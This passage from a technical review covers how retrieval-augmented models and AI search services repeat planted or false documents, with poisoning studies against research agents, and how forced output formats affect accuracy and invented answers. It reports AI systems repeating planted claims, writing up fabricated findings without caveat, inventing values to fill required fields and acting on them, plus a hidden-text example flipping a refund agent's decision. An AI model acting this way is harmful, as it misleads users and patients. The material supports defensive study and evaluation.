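The gains from helpful pages are uncertain because the scores without documents come from only 22 or 27 answers, but the largest losses are far too big to be due to chance. The other four models showed the same pattern, and with the most damaging set of documents, none of the six got more than 5 percent of the neutral general health questions right. Adversarial documents were not always more misleading, since the rewritten pages did less harm than the real harmful ones.

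Models resisted false documents better on COVID-19 than on the other subject, although GPT-4.1 was about equally accurate on both without documents. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that training may have emphasized COVID-19 misinformation more. The COVID-19 documents were also news articles, while the others were general web pages, which could explain part of the gap.

Accuracy also depended on what the user assumed. For Dupixent, a drug that does treat eczema, one version of the question began "My doctor told me that Dupixent can treat eczema", and another expressed disbelief. On general health questions without documents, GPT-4.1 got 92.5 percent right when the user's assumption was correct and 66.7 percent when it was wrong. A helpful page raised these figures to 97.4 and 93.0 percent, largely making up for the user's mistake, while a harmful page lowered them to 50.9 and 32.6 percent.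 Amirshahi and colleagues report that correct assumptions gave the best results and wrong ones the worst across all models, but their results include exceptions. For example, with harmful pages on general health, Claude 3.5 Haiku did slightly better on neutral questions than on those with a correct assumption.

They then gave GPT-4.1 mixtures of documents. The next table covers general health questions where the user's assumption was correct. All of its false documents come from the most damaging set.

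| Documents | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 92.5% |
| One false | 1.7% |
| One helpful, then one false | 39.1% |
| One false, then one helpful | 45.0% |
| Eight helpful passages and two false | 100% |
| Eight false passages and two helpful | 4.4% |

Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that helpful evidence can preserve robustness even when false documents are present. The table supports this when helpful passages are a large majority. With one helpful and one false document, GPT-4.1 scored much higher than with the false one alone, but less than half as high as with no documents. The score counts only whether a reply takes the right side, so a reply that reported the conflict without taking a side would presumably count as a failure.

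A search system may return mostly unhelpful results. When a ranking program chose ten passages for each question, more than nine in ten of those passages were adversarial, and GPT-4.1 answered 13.0 percent of the neutral general health questions correctly. Over three-quarters of the documents in the test collection were adversarial, so these figures aren't estimates for the open web.

Having genuine evidence also did not stop research agents from reporting false findings in *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026). The agents had a real dataset and a fabricated one, and in 49.56 percent of runs the final write-up contained the false findings with no caveat. The rate was 62.0 percent for Gemini, 55.3 for Claude and 31.3 for Codex. In some runs the agent questioned the validity of the real dataset instead.

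### Training a model to follow altered text

Developers can train a model to rely more on its documents by rewarding answers that match the text even when the text is false. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides 99,094 examples for this training. A program finds the name, date or number that answers a question, replaces it throughout the passage with another of the same type, and makes the replacement the new target answer. In one original passage, the Virgin Mary reputedly appeared to Bernadette Soubirous at Lourdes in 1858. In the altered version, she appeared to "Kiyomori", which becomes the target answer.

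Ju and colleagues have not yet trained a model on these examples, so how well they work is unknown. Every example has a passage that differs from the original source, and training would always reward the model for following the passage. A planted page presents the same situation, so a model that learned to do this well should repeat the planted claim.

Some examples could also teach a model to ignore signs that a text is wrong. One altered passage gives the actor David Soul's birthplace as "Amritsar, Illinois", although Amritsar is in India. A careful reader would suspect an error, but the target answer is "Amritsar".

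This training suits a system that only reads documents its owner controls, such as the hospital's guideline. A system that reads the open web would also need examples where the model should reject or question the text. Those examples would have to include information about the source. Otherwise cases A and B would be the same input with two different target answers, and the model could not learn both.

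### Planted pages and public assistants

Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* describes an experiment in which the reporter Thomas Germain published an article on a personal website. The article ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put Germain first, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the claim. Another reporter later published a rival article but failed to take first place. Germain suspects the attempt failed because several pages had repeated the original claim by then, including a BBC article that called it false.

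In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested such planting systematically in April 2026. They published articles about an invented concept on public websites and asked ten AI search services about it daily. Eight cited the articles within a week. The table shows how often five of those eight cited the articles and repeated their invented details, counting from the day each service first cited an article. Each row covers only 20 to 35 answers.

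| Service | Cited an article | Repeated invented details |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 93.7% | 53.3% |
| Doubao | 85.7% | 65.7% |
| Google AI | 45.5% | 6.1% |
| Perplexity | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 10.0% |

Some services cited a planted page much more often than they repeated its content, so the two are evidently different failures. The rates would be lower if they included the days before the first citation. Across the whole week and all three topics in the experiment, 17.5 percent of answers cited a planted article and 7.5 percent repeated its details.

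An invented concept is also an easy target, since no other page contradicts it and the model learned nothing about it in training. On an already widely discussed topic, services cited the planted articles in 18.8 percent of answers after the first citation and repeated their details in 3.5 percent. Liu and colleagues caution that the topics also differed in other ways. Some services still cited the articles over the four days after they were deleted.

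The same weakness affects medical information. Smithsonian magazine reports that ChatGPT might have told a user with sore, itchy eyes about "bixonimania", an illness that a researcher in Gothenburg and her team had made up.

### Defences at retrieval

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that a single planted page could make agents' reports recommend a fake compound 10 percent of the time, in an attack using 460 questions about dietary supplements. The study tested three defences: blocking unreliable sites, filtering what an agent reads and filtering what it writes. None reduced the problem without making the reports worse. Blocking sites also removes useful pages. The study found that 12.1 percent of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's answers to 176 questions pointed to content written by users, and a ban on all such content would remove those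 citations.

Adding reliable documents dilutes the false ones without discarding useful pages. In the experiment by Amirshahi and colleagues, one helpful document raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 1.7 percent to between 39 and 45 percent, which is still far too low for medical advice. Reaching 100 percent required four times as many helpful passages as false ones, and an attacker could prevent that ratio by publishing many pages.

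A warning in the prompt is easier to implement, and in MedMisBench it prevented some of the failures, but it could also make a model more likely to reject genuine corrections. A fair test of any defence would include both true and false changes to the documents and report the error rate for each, because otherwise a system that ignored its documents entirely would appear perfectly protected.

### False answers with full support

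If an assistant names Germain as the champion and cites Germain's article, its answer is false but fully supported by the citation. Citation precision and recall are both perfect because the article makes the same claim as the answer.

Support scores can even favour the worse of two systems. Here are four replies in case B, where the true dose is 10 mg and an intruder has changed the guideline to 5 mg:

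| Reply | Dose correct? | Supported by the guideline? |
|---|---|---|
| "5 mg", citing the guideline | No | Yes |
| "10 mg", citing the guideline | Yes | No |
| "10 mg", with no citation | Yes | No |
| "The guideline gives 5 mg, but the usual dose is 10 mg, so check with the pharmacy" | Gives both | In part |

The only fully supported reply is the one that could harm a patient. The last reply is probably the most useful to the nurse, but it would lose marks for its uncited statement about the usual dose. Counting only support from sources the hospital trusts would exclude a page like Germain's, but not the altered guideline, because the hospital trusts that file.

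## What forcing a format does to accuracy

To send a dose straight to its ordering software, a hospital needs a number in a known field, so it can't use a paragraph of prose, even a well-supported one. Constrained decoding can guarantee the field, but researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether it makes answers less accurate. Published estimates of its effect on accuracy range from large gains to losses of more than 25 points, mostly because the studies compared different things and counted correct answers differently.

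### The mask, one token at a time

A schema for the Tesla question might allow only outputs of the form `{"city": "..."}`. The first token then has to be an opening brace. Suppose the model gives the brace a probability of 0.2 and divides the other 0.8 among words such as "Tesla" and "The". At every step, the software does the following:

1. It sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero. "Tesla" and "The" drop out.
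2. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. The brace goes from 0.2 to 1.
3. It picks from the remaining tokens as usual, then works out which tokens the schema allows next.

If p(s) is the model's probability for token s, given everything written so far, the new probability at step t is

q(s) = p(s) / Z_t if the schema allows s, and 0 otherwise

where Z_t is the sum of p(s) over all the tokens that the schema allows. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call this sum the feasible mass. When it is close to 1, the mask changes little. When it is close to 0, the software forces the model onto text that it would almost never have written, and everything afterwards builds on that text.

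### Why the mask can't make the correct string less likely

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking does no harm under certain conditions. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Masking divides each of those by the feasible mass at that step, so for any output Y of T tokens that fits the schema,

P_masked(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

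Each Z is a sum of some of the probabilities at one step, so each Z and their product are at most 1. Dividing P(Y) by that product therefore can't lower P(Y). If the correct output fits the schema, masking never makes it less likely, and makes it more likely whenever the mask removes a token that had a nonzero probability at any step of that output.

The result also holds at temperature 0. If the model's most probable tokens already form the correct output, the schema allows all of them, so the mask changes nothing.

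The proof doesn't show that masking makes the best use of the information in the model. Suppose a model starts its output with answer A (probability 0.6) or answer B (0.4). It then produces a valid ending 10 percent of the time after A and 90 percent of the time after B. Without masking, 0.4 × 0.9 = 36 percent of outputs are valid and start with B. Masking makes every ending valid, so 40 percent of outputs are valid and start with B. The mask depends only on whether a valid ending exists, not on how likely one is, so it doesn't make A less likely.

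One could instead sample from the model's valid outputs in their original proportions. The valid outputs are A, with probability 0.06, and B, with probability 0.36, so B would be chosen 0.36 / 0.42, or 86 percent, of the time.

| Correct answer | Free generation, right and valid | Masking | Exact sampling from valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 36% | 40% | 86% |
| A | 6% | 60% | 14% |

If B is correct, Nguyen and colleagues would point to the gain from 36 to 40 percent, while a critic of masking would point to the gap between 40 and 86. Grammar-aligned decoding methods aim to reproduce the last column. The simplest method is to generate freely and discard invalid outputs, which takes 2.4 attempts on average in this example but far too many when valid outputs are rare. Exact sampling is intractable in general, so practical methods approximate it (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026,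 *The Format Tax*). The second row shows that exact sampling preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs, which help only when they favour the right answer.

### What the proof assumes

To measure how a mask affects accuracy, the prompt has to be the same with and without it. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer school arithmetic problems from GSM8K in JSON. It gave a correct answer in valid JSON 74.3 percent of the time when a short prompt described the format, and 46.9 percent of the time under a mask, which blocks tokens that would break the format. But the masked prompt left out the format instructions, so the mask may not have caused the drop. With a mask and no system prompt, three models scored between 15 and 52 percent. Lee and colleagues excluded that combination from their tests because it produced incoherent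 text.

The schema also has to allow the correct answer. In a small test by Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B classified film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative" with 94.6 percent accuracy. Limiting its output to those two words gave 94.8 percent accuracy. Banning both words and allowing only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad" lowered accuracy to 85.8 percent, because the prompt still asked for the banned words.

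Finally, the proof takes the model's reasoning as fixed and applies the mask only to the answer that follows. Many schemas put the reasoning in its own field, where the mask can alter it. The algebra still holds in this case because it applies to any valid output, including one that contains reasoning. With the same prompt, masking can't lower the share of outputs that are both right and valid, though it can lower the share that are right in any form.

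A model asked for a bare JSON answer might instead reason in prose 80 percent of the time and get 90 percent of those answers right. In the other 20 percent of cases, it writes only the JSON and is right half the time. A mask would make it write only the JSON every time.

| Scoring rule | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: the answer must be right and valid | 10% | 50% |
| Lenient: the answer must be right in any form | 82% | 50% |

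Strict scoring shows a gain of 40 points and lenient scoring a loss of 32, from the same outputs.

### Format, validity and reasoning constraints

Nguyen and colleagues divide constraints into three types by what they rule out. A format constraint fixes only the structure, such as a JSON object with an "answer" field that can hold any text. A validity constraint also rules out answers that can't be right, for instance by requiring a whole number from 0 to 999. A reasoning constraint restricts the steps the model may write before its answer.

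They measured the first two on a task in which the model joins the last letters of four names. For "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca", one model correctly listed o, y, a and a but then answered "oya". A constraint requiring exactly four letters corrected this to "oyaa". When Llama3-8B reasoned in prose before giving a JSON answer, its accuracy was 53.6 percent with the format constraint alone and 71.0 percent with the four-letter rule added, the largest such gain among ten models. But the rule reveals the answer's length, and few real questions offer such a strong hint.

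Tightening a schema can lower accuracy. When Reddy and colleagues changed the answer field for GSM8K from text to a whole number, accuracy fell by 3.4 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 18.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B. The 18.6-point drop may be too high, because it starts from 81.6 percent, which matches the 7-billion-parameter model's score in their main results. The 3-billion-parameter model scores 73.2 percent there. The proof doesn't rule out such a drop, because a number field has no quotation marks, so the correct output is a different string with its own probability.

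Constraints on reasoning have the least predictable effects on accuracy. Forcing replies to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally raised scores on mathematics problems, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 6.6 points on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) constrains how models review their own answers, using a mask to make them sort each error into a fixed set of categories.

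### The request or the decoder

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the dispute by reporting that strict formats could hurt models on reasoning tasks. JSON mode helped on some classification tasks, apparently by narrowing the choice of answers. When a model answered in prose first and converted the answer afterwards, accuracy barely changed. The models it tested are all old now. The same year, dottxt, a company that develops constrained-decoding software, published a reply that, according to Nguyen and colleagues, attributed the losses to unfair comparisons between masked and unmasked set-ups.

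Lee and colleagues separately measured the effects of asking for a format and enforcing it with a mask, which developers usually do together. Six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answered competition mathematics, graduate science and logic questions in free text, then in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, with and without a mask. The request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it without the mask.

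Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion after running 200 GSM8K problems with five random seeds each. Asking for JSON helped two of three models, and most of the harm came from the mask. Reddy and colleagues tested six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on 500 competition problems and also attributed the harm to the mask. In the table, positive numbers are points of accuracy lost and negative numbers are points gained.

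| Study | Models | Lost to the request | Lost to the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Six open models, average | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Verma | Qwen3-8B | −4.2 | 1.2 |
| Verma | gpt-oss-20b | −5.7 | 4.4 |
| Verma | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 25.3 |
| Reddy and colleagues | Six models, 1B to 14B | 0.2 to 5.2 | 9.4 to 27.6 |

### Why the measurements disagree

Some of the gap comes from averaging. The 1.6-point figure is an average over four formats and three kinds of question, including multiple-choice questions whose answer is one letter. For JSON on competition mathematics, Lee and colleagues' results imply that the mask lowered accuracy by about 4.3 points on average, and by almost 11 for SmolLM3-3B.

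The scoring rule explains more. Reddy and colleagues used lenient scoring when they separated the request from the mask, but their main results use strict scoring. Putting the two together for the competition problems gives these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | JSON requested, lenient scoring | JSON requested, strict scoring | Mask added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
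| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.3 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.0 | 27.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 |

The mask looks very harmful compared with the first column, but compared with the second it makes almost no difference or helps slightly. The two columns come from separate tests whose prompts may have differed, but the pattern is what we would expect from the proof. This is still not a good result for masking, because about 31 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were right but in the wrong format when it was only asked to use the format, and the mask raised its usable score by only 3 points.

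A scorer can also mark a right answer wrong because of its format. Lee and colleagues first scored the competition problems with a program, which rejected "10%" when the expected answer was "10". Replacing the program with a model judge cut the measured loss from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the original loss came from the scoring. In Galeone and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 2-9B got 88.4 percent of problems right but scored 0 under the strict rule, because it wrapped every answer in the marks that set off a block of code. GPT-4o did the same, so none of its answers were usable even though 95.7 percent were right. A line of code that removes the marks should have recovered nearly all of these answers.

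Nguyen and colleagues also count answers wrapped this way as failures. They found that masking never lowered accuracy when the prompt and output format stayed the same, but their scoring makes some of the gains very large. Gemma 2-9B's accuracy on GSM8K in JSON rose from 0 to 86.7 percent, while the share of its replies that a program could read rose from 0.2 to 100 percent. Masking can't have improved the model's arithmetic, so the gain must come from making its replies readable.

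Verma found that the accuracy lost to masking depends on the model, but results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that the rest of the set-up matters at least as much. Under a JSON mask on GSM8K, the model scored 80.9 percent in Reddy and colleagues' test, where the schema includes a field for the steps, and 55.2 percent in Verma's. In Galeone and colleagues' test, it scored 52.5 percent with no system prompt and 19.6 percent with a prompt that left out the format. Verma's chapter doesn't print the schema, but if the schema had no field for reasoning, the model would have had to answer without writing out the steps, which could explain a 25-point loss. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) treats such effects as a property of the model, prompt, decoding method, schema and validation software together.

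Some published drops in accuracy shouldn't be possible if the mask were the only difference. Under strict scoring, Qwen2.5-14B got 91.1 percent on GSM8K when Reddy and colleagues only requested JSON and 86.4 percent when they used a mask. Perhaps the prompts differed, or the mask forbade some spacing that the scorer would have accepted. Verma's first run understated Qwen3-8B's free-text accuracy, measuring 27 percent instead of the usual 92 or so, because the model's long reasoning mode was on and most replies hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

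### Newer closed models and changed answers

Most of the recent closed models that Lee and colleagues tested lost no accuracy when they used a format. When asked to use one, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points on average and Grok 4.1 Fast gained 2.5. Adding a JSON mask raised those gains to 1.6 and 4.3. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points with the request alone and 8.0 with the mask added. These are their makers' small or fast models, and newer ones have come out since, so the results show that the loss is avoidable but not how common it is today.

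Success with one format does not always carry over to others. GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.5 points when asked for a format and did well under a JSON mask, but its accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 59 points under an XML mask. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints," instead of calculating the answer. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output focused on JSON.

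The drop in average accuracy also understates how many answers changed. Among the open models, 24.1 percent of the answers that were right in free text became wrong when the prompt asked for a format, and 25.9 percent became wrong when a mask was also on. Average accuracy fell only from 61.5 percent to 57.3 percent with the prompt alone and to 55.7 percent with the mask added. Each model answered each question only once per condition, at temperature 1, so an unknown share of these changes is variation between runs.

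Flips were most common when the formatted reply was much longer or much shorter than the free one, and the flip rate exceeded 40 percent at the extremes. The formatted reply was usually shorter, by a median of 162 tokens. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that asking for a format shortens the visible reasoning. That would explain why most of the accuracy loss appears before any masking, and it suggests that a model should finish reasoning before it has to follow a format.

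### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

In the simplest version of this remedy, the model answers in ordinary prose and a second request converts the answer into the required format. This significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of open model, task and format, and lowered it in 2, compared with producing the formatted answer in one step. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before a single formatted answer raised accuracy in 43 combinations and lowered it in 11. The two-step method roughly doubles the number of tokens.

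Nguyen and colleagues tested a version called InWriting that needs less computation. The model writes freely until it produces its end marker. The software then turns on the mask, and the model adds a short JSON answer, which takes fewer than 15 extra tokens. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of InWriting and of reasoning inside a JSON field. Both methods use a mask.

| Model | GSM8K, reasoning inside JSON | GSM8K, reasoning first | Eight names, reasoning inside JSON | Eight names, reasoning first |
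|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.8 | 77.8 | 2.4 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 91.4 | 39.6 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.6 | 91.8 | 63.1 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9 | 93.9 | 62.7 | 70.5 |

The eight-name task is a longer version of the four-name last-letter task. In every row, models scored higher when they reasoned before writing the JSON, by very little for the Qwen models on GSM8K and by 26 points for Llama3-8B on the eight-name task. On the four-name task, however, Qwen3-8B did slightly better with its reasoning inside the JSON.

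Reddy and colleagues proposed draft-conditioned decoding, which has two steps. The model first writes an unrestricted draft. The software then adds the draft to the prompt and generates the final output under a mask that blocks tokens the format doesn't allow. The proposed explanation is based on feasible mass, the total probability the model gives to allowed tokens. With the draft in the prompt, the model gives more probability to the braces and field names that come next, so the mask has less to override.

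One example asks for x when 3(2x − 1) = 81. The answer is 14, but when a mask forced the format without a draft first, the model wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When the model wrote a draft first, it put nearly all its probability on 14.

Drafting raised strict accuracy on GSM8K from 15.2 to 39.0 percent for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 86.4 to 95.2 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model. Part of the gain comes from writing more text, but three models still gained 3 to 9 points on competition problems when both methods had the same number of tokens.

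When a model drafts an answer in free text and then copies it into JSON, the final answer is rarely better than the draft. Across four models, the second step corrected at most 3.3 percent of wrong drafts and kept only 73 to 84 percent of the right answers, a surprisingly large loss for a copying step. In two-step tests by Lee and colleagues, accuracy on competition mathematics was within a point of the models' free-text accuracy, or higher. Their models were newer, and their judge could recognise the same formula in different notation. Some of the losses in the four-model study may be right answers that a stricter scorer missed. Galeone and colleagues had this problem when Qwen2.5-7B doubled the backslashes in its formulas and their program stopped recognising the answers.

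A better prompt can sometimes replace the mask. Galeone and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 study a model's failures and rewrite its prompt over several rounds. With the new prompts and no mask, three open models gave correct and valid answers to 84 to 87 percent of GSM8K problems, and GPT-4o did so for 95 percent. Unlike a mask, a prompt can't guarantee that every output will be valid.

### Valid form, wrong content

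Small models gain the most from a guaranteed format, because they break formats most often. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling a function. Without a mask to enforce the schema, 79 to 100 percent of outputs fitted it, and with a mask all of them did.

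Some content errors also disappeared. On the receipt, two models had written prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. With the mask, they wrote the correct number. Chavan's content score rose from 0.77 to 0.99 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.78 to 0.99 for the 3-billion-parameter version, so the smaller model with a mask scored higher than the larger one without it. Each model did each task only once per condition, so small differences between these scores mean little.

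The mask could enforce a format but could not make a model understand the task. One task required two function calls, a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search, with or without the mask, because the schema allowed a single call. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan calls this a "hollow rescue". A stricter schema could have forced Qwen to make the second call, but it couldn't have ensured that the email was useful. If a schema requires a value that the input doesn't contain, the model may invent one.

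Verma saw the same limit in somewhat larger models. A schema raised the share of Qwen3-8B's function calls that were valid in form from 84.5 to 100 percent, but the share with the right function and arguments rose only from 52.0 to 57.5 percent. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrote valid calls every time even without the schema. Adding it changed nothing for them, and they got only about 55 percent of the calls right.

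### Reworded, shifted and hostile inputs

The main studies in this dispute used clean questions, so there is little direct evidence on whether a schema affects a model's robustness to typos, false claims or planted text. Two results from Nguyen and colleagues come close to testing this.

One experiment used three wordings of the GSM8K instructions, two of which differ only in sentence order. Without a mask, Qwen3-8B's strict accuracy in JSON averaged 56.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points across the three wordings. With a mask, it averaged 90.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Most of this stability comes from the format of the replies, since the share that a program could read rose from 63 to nearly 100 percent. That matters to anyone whose software reads the output, but it doesn't show that the model's reasoning became steadier.

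The eight-name task is a mild distribution shift from the four-name original. Across ten models that reasoned before answering, average accuracy fell from 64.6 to 34.3 percent without a mask and from 74.5 to 43.1 percent with one. The mask raised accuracy by about 10 points with four names and about 9 with eight, so it did not reduce the drop of about 30 points.

A schema limits what an attacker can make a model write. If an airline's refund agent can answer only "approve" or "deny", text hidden in a customer's message can't make it write anything else. But the hidden text can still turn a denial into an approval, because both answers fit the schema.

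## Required fields when the input holds no answer

Suppose an airline's refund agent also has to record why a customer cancelled, and its schema allows only "weather", "illness" or "schedule change". If a customer's message gives no reason, any of the three values would be a guess, and constrained decoding prevents the model from replying that the reason is missing. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues that masking does no harm doesn't apply here, because it assumes that some correct output fits the schema, and in this case none does.

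A developer who tests the schema only on complete messages won't see the problem. It appears with a distribution shift, for instance when a new booking form stops asking for the reason. The usual remedy is an **escape value**, a permitted value that reports the lack of an answer:

```json
{"reason": {"enum": ["weather", "illness", "schedule_change", "insufficient_evidence"]}}
```

OpenAI's developer guide requires every field in a schema to appear in the output, but a developer can make a field effectively optional by also allowing null, JSON's empty value. The guide warns that a model will always try to fit the schema, so it may make things up when the input is unrelated to the schema.

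### One question in three formats

*PhantomFill* (Usman, July 2026) measures how often models make up an answer when the input doesn't contain one. Its test inputs are unanswerable by design. Forty are social media posts that show engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. The other twenty are customer support tickets that give details such as the call's length and priority, but no transcript. Any definite statement about what the repliers think or what the caller said is therefore invented, and a program can detect it without judging whether it is plausible.

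Each model received the same input and question in three formats:

1. **Free text:** two to four sentences of prose.
2. **Schema with escape values:** JSON in which every field can hold "insufficient_evidence" or null.
3. **Required fields:** JSON with a sentiment chosen from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote, with no escape value.

Usman defines the Coerced Fabrication Rate as the share of replies in the third format that assert something definite in an unanswerable field. Usman also defines the Escape Utilization Rate as 100 percent minus the share of replies in the second format that contain an invention, so a reply that breaks the format without inventing anything also counts as using the escape. For the social media posts, the table gives the percentage of replies that contained an invention. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except the two JSON figures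 for Claude Opus 4.8, which come from 53.

| Model | Free text | Schema with escape values | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B (each) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
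| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |

As a control, Usman gave the models tickets with a transcript and posts with three real replies that agreed with each other. The four closed models filled in every required field correctly on the complete tickets, so the ones that refused to fill in the empty tickets weren't refusing because of the form itself.

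### How much the format explains

Usman concludes that the form itself causes the inventions, and the results for GPT-5.5 support this. The model invented something in one of 40 free-text replies and in all 40 replies with required fields, a difference far too large to be chance. It invented nothing when the schema included escape values for "no evidence", which shows that the lack of such a value caused the inventions, not the use of JSON.

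For most of the other models, the format explains few of the invented answers. Eight of the nine open models already invented an answer in 82 to 100 percent of free-text replies, so required fields could add at most 18 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented answers slightly less often with a schema than in free text, and escape values cut Gemma 4 26B's rate from 88 to 60 percent. The average rate across all thirteen models rose from 75 percent in free text to 85 percent with required fields, and GPT-5.5 accounts for most of that increase.

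The sentiment field has no honest value, so every reply that fits the schema counts as a fabrication. The Coerced Fabrication Rate, including the 100 percent scores, therefore mostly measures how often a model obeys the format. The free-text replies were scored differently, by a model judge that agreed with a second judge 93 percent of the time. Errors by the judge could shift a score by a few points, but not by 98 points.

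The free-text replies show that GPT-5.5 can say that evidence is missing when the format allows it. They don't show what the model represented internally while it filled in the form, so they don't establish Usman's claim that it "knew there was nothing to say". Testing that claim would take something like the probes Haller and colleagues trained on internal activations.

### Whether models use the escape value

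The schemas in the main test were only requests, so a model could still reply in prose. Usman therefore repeated the test on five open models with constrained decoding. Without escape values, they invented answers in 98 to 100 percent of trials. With escape values, the rate was 100 percent for all five. Not one model used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. In 12 trials, a model did use one for a fourth field, the level of controversy, after inventing answers for the others. (The text counts 203 trials, while the table adds up to 200.)

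Usman reads this pattern as models declining to use the escape when it would mean giving no answer. A simpler explanation is that these models treated a popular post as enough evidence of people's feelings. All five had invented answers in at least 82 percent of their free-text replies, where they were free to say that the input held no answer. Usman did not run GPT-5.5 or the Claude models under constrained decoding, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that is careful in free text would stay careful under that constraint.

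Newer evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where the list of options is much like a field with fixed values. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions, after filtering out questions where another option might be defensible. The models could choose ABSTAIN and were told that a wrong choice would lose points. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 11.6 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 20.7 percent of the time, although both had answered over 96 percent of the original questions correctly.

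The instructions affected the error rate more than the size of the penalty did. On questions that Gemini 3.0 Flash reliably answered correctly in their original form, it chose a wrong option 31 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, and 9 percent of the time when the prompt also explained that there might be no valid option. Doubling or halving the penalty barely changed these rates.

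Models also use an escape value less when the alternatives look plausible. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models on lists where "none of the above" was the only right choice. They chose it in 93 to 100 percent of lists with random wrong options, but in only 7 to 37 percent of lists with the original wrong options from a set of European Court of Human Rights cases. Testing an escape value on obviously irrelevant inputs would therefore make it look more effective than it is.

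### Fixed lists, free strings and broken formats

On the support tickets, how often GPT-5.5 invented an answer depended on the kind of field. When the fields were required, it invented a customer sentiment on all 20 tickets, for example inferring that a caller with three earlier contacts was "frustrated". It invented complaints on 3 tickets. It never invented a quote, and wrote "no quote available" instead. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which says GPT-5.5 quotes customers it never heard. A model can write a disclaimer in a text field, but it can choose one from a fixed list only if the developer has included it.

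Software that takes a customer quote from a text field may publish a disclaimer such as "no quote available" as the customer's words, so a null value is safer if the software can handle it.

A model can also act on a value it has invented. In a case from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist but didn't name the company. The agent chose Apple and added it. When the user later named Zeta Corp, the agent added that too, but Apple stayed on the list.

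Some models avoided inventing anything by breaking the schema. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on all 40 posts, explaining in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39 of 53 trials. On the tickets, Opus returned valid JSON in its own structure, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. A program could parse this reply, but software expecting the original fields would still fail. These refusals were possible only because the schema was a request, and enforcing it with a mask would have blocked both the prose and the new structure.

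A written instruction did not reliably prevent invented answers either. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to state when there was no reaction data. With required fields, four of them still invented answers every time. Phi-4 stopped inventing answers but returned null in every field, which the schema didn't allow. Opus mostly refused with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials, and ten invented answers out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 72 percent, so the instruction may have helped those four models a little.

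### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

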